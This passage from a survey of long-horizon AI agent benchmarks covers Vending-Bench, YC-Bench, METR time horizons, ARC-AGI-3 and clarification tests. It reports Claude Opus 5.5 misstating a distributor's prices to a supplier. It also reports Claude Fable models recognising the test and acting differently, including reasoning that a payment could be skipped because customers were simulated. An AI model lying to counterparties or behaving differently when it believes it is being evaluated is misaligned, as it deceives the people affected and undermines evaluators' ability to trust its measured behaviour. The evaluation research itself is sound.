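That figure depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its window until day 111. Without it, the correlation across the other eight models is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and worst results are also identical to the cent, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. But even a high correlation would not prove that a full window causes failure. An agent that does little each day gets through many simulated days before its window fills and before it has had much opportunity to go wrong, so the two dates could move together for that reason alone.

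The other evidence for their view is better. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window had filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. GPT-4o mini did worse with larger windows when Backlund and Petersson tested it at 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, although they ran each setting only five times. The transcripts also show a specific cause, the misunderstood delivery, that is unrelated to how much text the model can see.

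So growing input alone does not explain the breakdowns, and Backlund and Petersson claim no more than that. Memory may still have played a part. Five of the nine models stopped selling between 2 and 15 days after their context windows filled, as one would expect if useful information had just dropped out of the context. Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad but never read them back.

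### Vending-Bench 2

Later in 2025 Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, replaced the test with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*. The company says the changes draw on its experience with real vending machines. Some suppliers now try to cheat the agent by quoting absurd prices or switching the goods after a deal, and even honest suppliers expect to haggle. Deliveries run late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. To compensate, the agent has better tools for notes and reminders.

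Every agent that avoids bankruptcy now plays a full simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. Unsold stock no longer counts. This closes a loophole in the original, where Sonnet's highest-scoring run piled up products in storage and ordered more when it could have restocked from there. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens.

In the newest scores, from November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon finished with $16,484 and GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on the leaderboard. The difference is smaller than the margin of error on Astra's score (±$1,074). Epoch AI's description of the test cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The best model earns about 26% of that. The estimate is a less solid yardstick than the original's human run, which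 was small but produced an actual result.

Scores have risen steadily. Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the scores of the record-setting models and found a gain of $822 a month. At that pace, a model would reach $63,000 in four to five years, but the trend may not stay linear, and a single machine has a limited number of customers.

The best models now mostly avoid the breakdowns seen in early 2025. They use their tools at a constant rate throughout the simulated year, and they differ from weaker models partly in the prices they get from suppliers. The test was designed to measure whether an agent stays coherent, but its results now also depend partly on how well the agent bargains.

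Newer models do not always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, less than the $11,182 earned by its predecessor, Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, or 93% of Astra's score. A run with Sol cost $104 in computing fees, compared with $810 for Astra.

A bank balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its old distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. In another run, a supplier matched a quote that Opus had invented. Lying isn't necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied.

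Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November, with $9,628, although it is among the strongest models on other tests. 新智元 reports that the model identified the benchmark and repeated from the original paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model treated this as a possible trap. It placed small orders, missed the bulk discounts and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution only partly explains its low score.

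This is an unusual kind of contamination. The model had no answer key to memorise, and knowing the rules did not obviously help it. That knowledge may have done harm, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation can behave differently. In a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026), Andon Labs showed a slide in which Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

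### Mistakes that take months to show

He, Jain and colleagues (2026) designed *YC-Bench* so that the consequences of decisions take longer to appear than in a vending machine business, where a bad price affects the next day's sales. The agent runs a simulated startup for a year, starting with $200,000 and a fixed staff, and earns money by accepting contracts from clients. Missing a deadline costs 35% of the advertised payment and damages the company's reputation. Every completed contract raises the salaries of the employees who worked on it, so a company that completes many low-paying contracts can go bankrupt.

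About a third of the contracts come from dishonest clients. These clients offer attractive payments, but once the agent accepts, the simulation increases the work until the deadline is nearly impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from its own failures, and it sees just the last 20 turns. Its one permanent memory is a scratchpad that the harness shows it every turn. If it doesn't write down a dishonest client's name, it will probably sign with that client again.

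The benefits of good decisions also accumulate. A client that trusts the company requires up to half less work per contract, so the staff can complete more contracts. The most successful models concentrated on one or two clients early, and they were already visibly ahead of the rest after about 60 simulated days.

The study tested 12 models on the simulation, each with three random seeds. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average and GLM-5 with $1.21 million, at about an eleventh of the computing cost. GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Two other models made a profit, and the remaining seven ended the year with less than they started with. Half of the models accepted contracts from dishonest clients more often than they would have by choosing at random. Failure to spot these clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies, and in two-thirds of all runs the scratchpad contained no list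 of clients to avoid.

He et al. found that scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. This is consistent with the Vending-Bench result. A bigger context window does not help an agent that misreads a delivery email, but an agent that can see only the last 20 turns needs notes to learn from a failure 50 turns ago. However, the finding is a correlation across 36 runs, and capable models may both keep better notes and make better decisions for other reasons.

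Like Vending-Bench, YC-Bench scores a year of decisions by one sum of money. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run vending machines at several sites, points out that such final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded. One remedy is to analyse the scratchpads and missed deadlines, as He and colleagues did.

### Getting better during the task

Longer tasks can also help an agent if it learns as it goes. *EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's research group Seed, has 134 tasks and gives an agent at least 12 hours for each. The tasks include rewriting large programs, writing proofs that a computer can check, and playing games that take people tens of hours to master. According to the researchers' records, human experts take an average of 57 hours per task.

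The agent works in a sealed environment, where it can run its own tests. At any time, it can submit its work to a second environment, which scores it against hidden criteria and returns feedback. The harness also scores the work at fixed intervals, but the agent doesn't see those results. ByteDance ran each of five models three times on every task, for a total of about 38,000 hours.

On a single task, progress was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. Averaged over all 134 tasks, it followed a smooth curve:

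*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹 / *t*)^β).

*S*(*t*) is the best score within *t* hours, *S*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time at which it reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model with a ceiling of 60 points, a midpoint of two hours and β = 1 has 30 points after two hours, 45 after six and 51 after twelve. Another sixty hours raise its score only to 58.

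*EdgeBench* explains the shape by treating a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes neighbouring ones easier. In the simplest version, every achievement helps every other equally. If *x* is the share already unlocked and *u* = ln(*t* / *t*ₘᵢ𝒹) measures time on a logarithmic scale, then

d*x*/d*u* = β*x*(1 − *x*).

Progress is slow while little is unlocked, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again when little remains. Solving the equation gives the curve above, where *x* is the score divided by its ceiling.

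For all five models, the curve accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation over 12 hours. It fits nearly as well in runs of 28 hours (80 tasks, four models) and 72 hours (18 tasks, two models). A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of a 12-hour run to within one point on a 100-point scale.

Some of this close fit is to be expected, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can fit many smooth, rising averages. Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39, so the data barely favour this formula over them. A plain logarithm fit worse, with an error of 0.72. The forecasts are stronger evidence than the fit.

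The score also never falls, because *S*(*t*) records the best result so far. An agent that wrecks its program in the ninth hour keeps its score from the eighth, whereas an agent running a vending machine business can lose what it earned earlier. The formula describes how fast agents find better solutions. It does not prove that they reliably avoid disasters or that errors no longer accumulate.

Agents did better in one continuous run than in several fresh attempts of the same total length, so they were using what they had learned and not just having more tries. Learning speed roughly doubled every three months across generations of models, but that estimate covers only models released since September 2025, less than a year before the study, which is long enough for only about three doublings.

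### METR's time horizon

The benchmarks above measure task length by the agent's steps or hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures it by how long a skilled person needs. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

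To estimate it, METR first has people with relevant expertise do a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. Next, each model attempts the same tasks. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, with the logarithm of the human time as the input. The fitted chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β),

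where *h* is the time horizon and β again sets the steepness. This is the *EdgeBench* curve in mirror image, falling as tasks get longer where the other rises as the agent works longer. A model with *h* = 60 minutes and β = 1 completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

If steps failed independently, with the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of human work, the success rate of a model with a one-hour horizon would halve with each additional hour. It would complete only 6% of four-hour tasks. METR's curve can fall much more gently, depending on β. Either way, half the attempts at tasks as long as the horizon fail. Someone who needs 80% reliability from the model in the example can give it 15-minute tasks, but not one-hour ones.

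The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale. The slope of a straight line through the points gives the doubling time.

When METR published the method in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time had fallen to around 135 days in 2025, from 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to the introduction to an interview with METR's David Rein in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026).

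Early in 2026 METR revised its tasks, removing flawed ones and adding longer ones. Based on the new estimates, the analysis *METR Time Horizons* reported that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By November there was no sign of a slowdown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

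Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The small difference from 3.6 months is not a concern, because METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The first and last points of the trend therefore come from different tests.

### Why the measurement is getting harder

The November report's full title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". One reason is a shortage of long tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). With β = 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes 77% of eight-hour tasks and 96% of one-hour tasks. The model would fail few tasks in a test of this kind, so METR would have to estimate the 50% point by extrapolating the curve well beyond the longest task.

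Longer tasks cost more to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Human performance also becomes a less useful baseline once models match it. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans they tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

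Some work cannot be scored by a program. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the central question is how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to define. Progress may well be faster on checkable tasks because developers can train models on them directly. METR therefore added tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but people have to judge the results, and a 27-hour piece of work takes a long time to read.

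## Tasks with unstated rules and goals

Because most of METR's tasks involve software, a model that does well may have recognised a task from its training instead of working it out. Designers of abstract tasks try to prevent this by using games with no words, familiar objects or instructions, so that a model can't rely on knowledge of a subject.

The best-known tests of this kind come from the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His first test, ARC-AGI-1, is a collection of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle, but the test remained hard for AI systems until 2024.

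Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now thinks that developers can prepare models even for puzzles like these. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the foundation's newest test, a model writes new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, little in a hidden puzzle is new to the model.

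The foundation believes this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while reasoning about a puzzle, called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC puzzles use this colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the code. The model had evidently learned the format, though the example doesn't show how much that helped.

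Removing the subject therefore isn't enough if all the tasks have the same form. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games that each have their own unstated rules.

### How a game works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. At each turn the agent receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours, or a short series of grids if something moves. It replies with one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell by its coordinates. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions give no advantage. The model learns from the standard prompt that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what counts as winning.

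The foundation wants the games to test four abilities. Suppose the picture shows a blue square, grey walls and an orange outline. The agent presses a key and sees the square slide left (*exploration*). After a few more presses, it concludes that the square always slides until it hits a wall, so it can predict the square's next move (*modelling*). It notices that the outline has the same shape as the square and guesses that the square belongs inside (*goal-setting*). It then works out which slides lead there and changes the plan if one goes wrong (*planning and execution*).

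The designers allow only knowledge that almost everyone has: objects persist and can collide, shapes can be inside one another, things fall and bounce, and some things seem to pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures such as keys, and green never means "go". Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

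Without a check against luck, an agent could win by pressing keys at random, which was a problem in a preview competition in the summer of 2025. The winning entry used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, tried them, and scored 12.58%. ARC Prize concluded that some preview games were "too friendly to random search". For the final games, the designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they allow a higher success rate in the tutorials. Random play wins the opening level of one public game, ls20, once in 355 attempts.

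They also tried to keep the games different from one another. They tested this by asking whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

### Public games, hidden games and human players

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55, the *semi-private* set, to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the developers' servers. It keeps the last 55 *fully private* for its annual competition, where entries run without internet access.

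The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practice on the public set should help less with them. The foundation excludes public-set scores from its official leaderboard. To show how little such a score can mean, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

For the human comparison, the foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. Participants were paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, which they had never seen before, with a limit of 20 to 30 minutes. In total, 486 people tried 414 candidate games. A game qualified only if at least two of the about ten people who tried it completed every level.

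The foundation therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people as a group but not of a typical person. The figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show 342 attempts at the public games, which are the easier ones, and 145 successes (42%). All ten players solved the game r11l, but only two of twelve solved sp80.

### Counting actions

The score is called *relative human action efficiency*, or RHAE. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they used and takes the upper median, which is third place among either four or five players. If *h* is that person's number of actions and *a* is the agent's, the level score is

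*S* = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²).

An agent that doesn't finish the level gets zero. This version follows ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The formula in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the report's text also gives 1.15 as the maximum.

Later levels count for more. In a game with *n* levels, of which the agent completes the first *k*, the game score is

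*E* = min((1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*), (1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)).

The total is the average over all games.

Suppose the human baseline for level 4 of a six-level game is 30 actions, and an agent needs 60. Its level score is (30 / 60)² = 0.25. If the agent matches the baseline on the first three levels and fails at level 5, its game score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 21 = 7 / 21, or 33%. If it had also matched the baseline on level 4, it would have scored 10 / 21, or 48%, the maximum for completing only the first four levels.

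Squaring increases the penalty for extra actions. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. The harness stops the agent at five times the baseline to save money. The formula doesn't penalize reasoning, so an agent may think for an hour before each action or run calculations in a tool without lowering its score. The score measures how much an agent learns from each action, not how much computing it uses, though the leaderboard also shows the cost of each run.

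The median baseline for a late level is stricter than it sounds, because it includes only people who reached that level and finished it. ARC Prize relaxed the scoring after launch. It originally used the second-best player as the baseline, so one lucky choice by that person could lower everyone else's score. It also capped each level at 100%. The cap is now 115%, so an agent can make up for a slow level with faster ones and reach a total of 100% without matching people on every level. ARC Prize says the two changes together had an effect of about half a percentage point.

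### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The best score The Decoder reported at launch was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the foundation's revised figures, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%. An agent that completed only the tutorial of every six-level game, at human pace, would score 1/21, or about 4.8%. The first models must therefore have failed most tutorials or wasted many moves on them.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% when ARC Prize tested it that spring, but scores then rose very quickly. The table combines results from ARC Prize's results page, its September post on GPT-6 Astra, and the 4 December results reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. The *standard harness* is ARC Prize's own and gives every model the same simple interface. A *provider's adapter* uses the memory features that the model's developer offers its customers.

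| Listed in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The results page lists one score for each model without naming the harness. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is presumably the adapter score, since Faisal gives 81.2% for the standard harness.

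ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Its best run in the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, and the run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game. The human testers played about nine games per session, so each game cost the foundation roughly $15 plus any bonus. More reasoning made Astra cheaper to run. At medium effort in the standard harness, it scored 38.6% and cost $48,090 because it needed many more moves.

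Smaller systems have also improved. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, although nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours.

The foundation is already planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require an agent to come up with new ideas. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years.

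### The dispute over memory

The gap between the two columns dates from an argument in July. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on simple-looking games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness.

The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its replies. According to the technology site Noqta, the model could see that it had moved a purple block, but not the hypothesis behind the move. Once the conversation passed about 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, so the model lost what it had learned at the start.

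OpenAI turned on two settings already available to its customers. *Retained reasoning* preserves the model's reasoning between moves, and *compaction* summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text per game. It solved all six levels of the game cd82, in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level.

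Some comparisons exaggerated the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the official scores of 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Those official scores come from the harder semi-private games, so these figures don't show that Sol beat Opus 5. The fair baseline is the 13.3%, which means the settings tripled Sol's score, as OpenAI claimed in its title.

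The foundation used a standard setup for two reasons. Different memory features make it harder to attribute a difference in scores to the models, and a harness can contain its builders' intelligence. The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried those harnesses on the others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without the harness.

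This supports the foundation's view that hand-built strategies may not carry over to new games. But it also shows that a model can score 0% even when it is able to play, which was OpenAI's complaint.

The most successful harness on the public games, described by Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. The team reached 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing either model. But when a game scored below 80, they reran it with Fable 5 and kept the better result, which biases the overall score upward. They also tested only the public games, so the 99% is weak evidence about performance on games the team could not have seen.

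OpenAI's settings are different because they contain nothing about ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted this in response to the July post. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, but considered general settings available to every customer fair, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". In September the foundation published both kinds of score for Astra.

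The standard score therefore measures how well a model plays when it can keep only what it chooses to write down. This is a real skill, tested under the same conditions for every model, but few customers would use a model this way. The adapter score is closer to ordinary use and measures the model and its memory features together. The ranking also depends on which setup is used. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by about two with the adapters. The competition scores measure what a team can build around an open model with limited hardware.

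Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. At that setting, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from a better record of the game. But the title overstates the harness's role. Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same memory features, even on easier games, so most of the difference between Sol and Astra must come from the models.

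### Why scores rose so fast

Better memory handling clearly explains part of the rise, but not the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% within the standard harness, where memory could help only if newer models took better notes. Astra apparently did, since ARC Prize found that it described each game in a compact code of its own, with logical rules for how things move. In one game it used a few symbols to record the level, the direction of a central hub and the length of each mechanism. Frieder's agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, although Frieder credits its score to many choices rather than any single component.

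Another possibility is that the newer models are simply more capable. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, only four points more than Sol. This small difference might still explain a gain of 55 percentage points, because RHAE magnifies small improvements. An agent that halves its number of actions quadruples its level score, and an agent that gets past one hard level can earn credit on the more valuable levels after it.

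General reasoning ability doesn't predict the scores well, though. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored similarly on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%), but on ARC-AGI-3 they scored 72.4% and 2.6%. This gap suggests that Sonnet has a more specific skill that Inkling lacks, although different harnesses may account for some of the difference.

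Practice could have produced such a skill. A developer can train a model on the 25 public games and on thousands of generated imitations. The foundation foresaw this and calls it domain-specific overfitting. The hidden games limit the benefit of memorising particular rules, but every game has the same grid and controls, and a tutorial followed by harder levels. A model could also learn from practice games to try each key once, write down what changed and look for matching shapes. Some of these habits would help only in ARC-AGI-3 and others would help with almost any unfamiliar task, but the scores alone don't show which kind a model has learned.

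An evaluator could isolate the effect of memory by running Sol and Astra on the same hidden games with both setups. Three of the four scores are in the table, and the closest substitute for the fourth is Sol's 38.3% on the public games.

The most useful test for the effect of practice would be new games that require the same abilities but look different, perhaps with sounds or short texts instead of a coloured grid. A model that had mainly practised the format would do much worse on them. Researchers could also train two copies of an open model, only one of them on imitation ARC games, and compare both on the hidden games and on unrelated tasks. If the practice raised only the ARC scores, it would count as training for the test.

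If general ability is the main explanation, the gains should appear in other unfamiliar settings. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) was impressed by Astra's game models but considered their robustness the key question and expected many failures on open-ended work. Two months later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own work tasks. Such work requires much more than learning new rules, however, so another unfamiliar game is a closer comparison.

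### An obscure game with a rulebook

Epoch AI built such a test, EBR-bench, from *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known board game played mostly with cards. The player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, the agent receives the full rulebook, a list of the cards and a map, but it lacks experience with the game. The part of the game that Epoch uses takes a person two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of attempts.

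In EBR-bench, the agent plays 10 or 30 times and can take notes. It knows that only the final 20% of playthroughs count, so it can use the first 80% to experiment. EBR-bench gives the agent plenty of time to learn and measures whether it uses that time, whereas ARC-AGI-3 penalises every wasted move the first time an agent encounters a task.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the models' scores stayed flat over 30 playthroughs of the board game. They remained far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that Epoch expects of an expert (a figure based on one experienced player). Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but only because they started higher.

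The agents mishandled "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round, and a random player loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, so their days lasted about 8 rounds, compared with the expert's 15.

The agents also experimented too little. The player can build 32 basic types of deck, and the best deck may be worth twice as many points as the worst. Yet each model used a single type in at least half of its practice runs, and one used no other type. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more. The agents therefore struggled to follow good advice, as well as failing to discover it themselves.

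GPT-6 Astra was the first model that Epoch AI found to score above the median human on average, and it sometimes matched the best human players. This is some evidence of general ability, because practice on coloured grids would do little to teach a model to play a card game. But the higher average could again mean that the model started out better, not that it learned more from each attempt.

Much of Astra's success also came from a single overpowered card. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting it. Finding the card is a legitimate part of learning the game, but it let Astra avoid the tactical problems that had defeated earlier models, so Epoch has banned the card.

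EBR-bench also depends on *Earthborne Rangers* staying obscure. The game has a published rulebook and a fixed set of cards, so a developer who wanted a higher score could train a model to play it. Epoch thinks that focused training could improve a model's play and that AI companies have probably not tried it. ARC-AGI-3 is better protected because its hidden games remain unknown even when everyone knows the format.

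## Instructions that leave things out

An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 can learn the unstated rules only by acting. When a person's instructions leave something out, the agent can also ask that person, and evaluators can test whether it does.

Suppose a manager tells an agent, "Book a table for the team dinner on Friday." The number of guests is a *missing fact*, with a right answer that somebody knows. The request also contains *ambiguous wording*, since "Friday" could mean this week or next, and "team" could mean five people or the whole department. The manager may have *unstated preferences*, such as a quiet room and a limit of $60 a head. Even with all of this settled, the *goal allows many good results*, because a dozen restaurants might do equally well.

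The agent can ask the manager, investigate (the calendar invitation may list the guests), infer (the last three team dinners began at seven) or guess. Investigating takes none of the manager's time, so it usually makes sense to start there. Whether to ask about the rest depends on the stakes. If there is a 20% chance of picking the wrong Friday, and a wrong booking takes an hour to sort out, guessing wastes an average of 12 minutes, so it is better to ask a question that takes the manager one minute. The agent can guess about a window seat, because a wrong guess would do almost no harm.

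### Removing details from a complete task

Evaluators usually start with a complete task, such as booking for eight people on Friday 12 June for under $60 each. They remove or blur some details and give the agent the rest. They give the full version to a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person who set the task and answers the agent's questions. A program then checks the result against the full version, and some tests also score the agent's questions.

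Benchmarks often use a language model to remove information from instructions. One prompt in *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding agents, tells the model to find and delete the core goal of a programming problem but keep the description of the inputs. The missing detail also has to matter, so *LHAW* (2026), which removes details from long tasks, checks that agents reliably fail without them.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a vague summary. A second copy of GPT-4o played the person who had reported the issue, with access to the full report, the developers' discussion and the names of the files to change. It answered questions using only this material, and replied that it didn't have the information when the answer wasn't there.

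All six models solved more issues when they could ask questions than when they had only the summary, and they solved the most with the full report. When it could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report score, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

In that experiment, however, the prompt told the agents that the user had hidden details and required them to ask. Without such a prompt, they almost never did. In a second experiment, each agent received either the full report or the summary and decided whether to ask. With the strongest encouragement to ask, Sonnet 4 chose correctly 89% of the time. It asked needless questions on 3% of the full reports and failed to ask on 18% of the summaries. With neutral wording, it failed to ask on 44% of the summaries. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, while Llama, under moderate encouragement, asked questions on 95% of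 the full reports. An agent that uses answers well may therefore still fail to ask when it needs them.

The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of their quality. When forced to ask questions, Qwen asked six per task on average. Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much information with four, because it explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Qwen sometimes searched for a file even after the user had told it where the file was.

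The original issues are public, which weakens the comparison. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that leaked data may explain some of the better scores on the summaries. A model that memorized the original issue in training would not need to ask for the details the summary omits.

According to *CONTRA* (2026), coding agents that decide for themselves whether to ask clarifying questions often fail to ask necessary ones. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, has a model write several programs for the same request and asks a question where they behave differently, but this produces many unnecessary questions.

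### Bigger jobs and newer models

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with current models and larger jobs. Its 100 tasks come from software projects for which clients on the freelance marketplace Upwork each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client for as many rounds as it chooses, then gets no more answers. One copy of the agent then writes the software, which must pass every test. Another copy answers questions about what the client wants, with 512 questions across all the tasks. This split keeps the questions from revealing requirements to the copy that writes the software.

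GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without contacting the client, 49% after asking questions and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. The lowest figures probably exaggerate the harm of not asking, because the tests can run a program only if it has the expected commands and input formats. An agent may have to learn these from the client, so a sensible program with a different command could fail.

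GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, completing 67% of the tasks after asking questions. Agents did not always understand the answers they got. Depending on the model, they answered incorrectly when questioned on 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. They explained another 6% to 8% of all requirements correctly but failed to implement them.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of gap in instructions. Each of its 48 tasks has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) are either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran each of five models in each of four harnesses three times on every version, 20,160 runs in all.

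Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask usually left the task unfinished. Huang and colleagues therefore also estimated how often agents would have succeeded if their questions had been answered. For each run in which an agent asked something, they replaced the result with that agent's average on the complete version. The table gives averages over all 20 combinations of model and harness. Success means finishing the task without breaking a constraint.

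| Version of the task | Finished | Kept the constraints | Success | Estimated success with answers |
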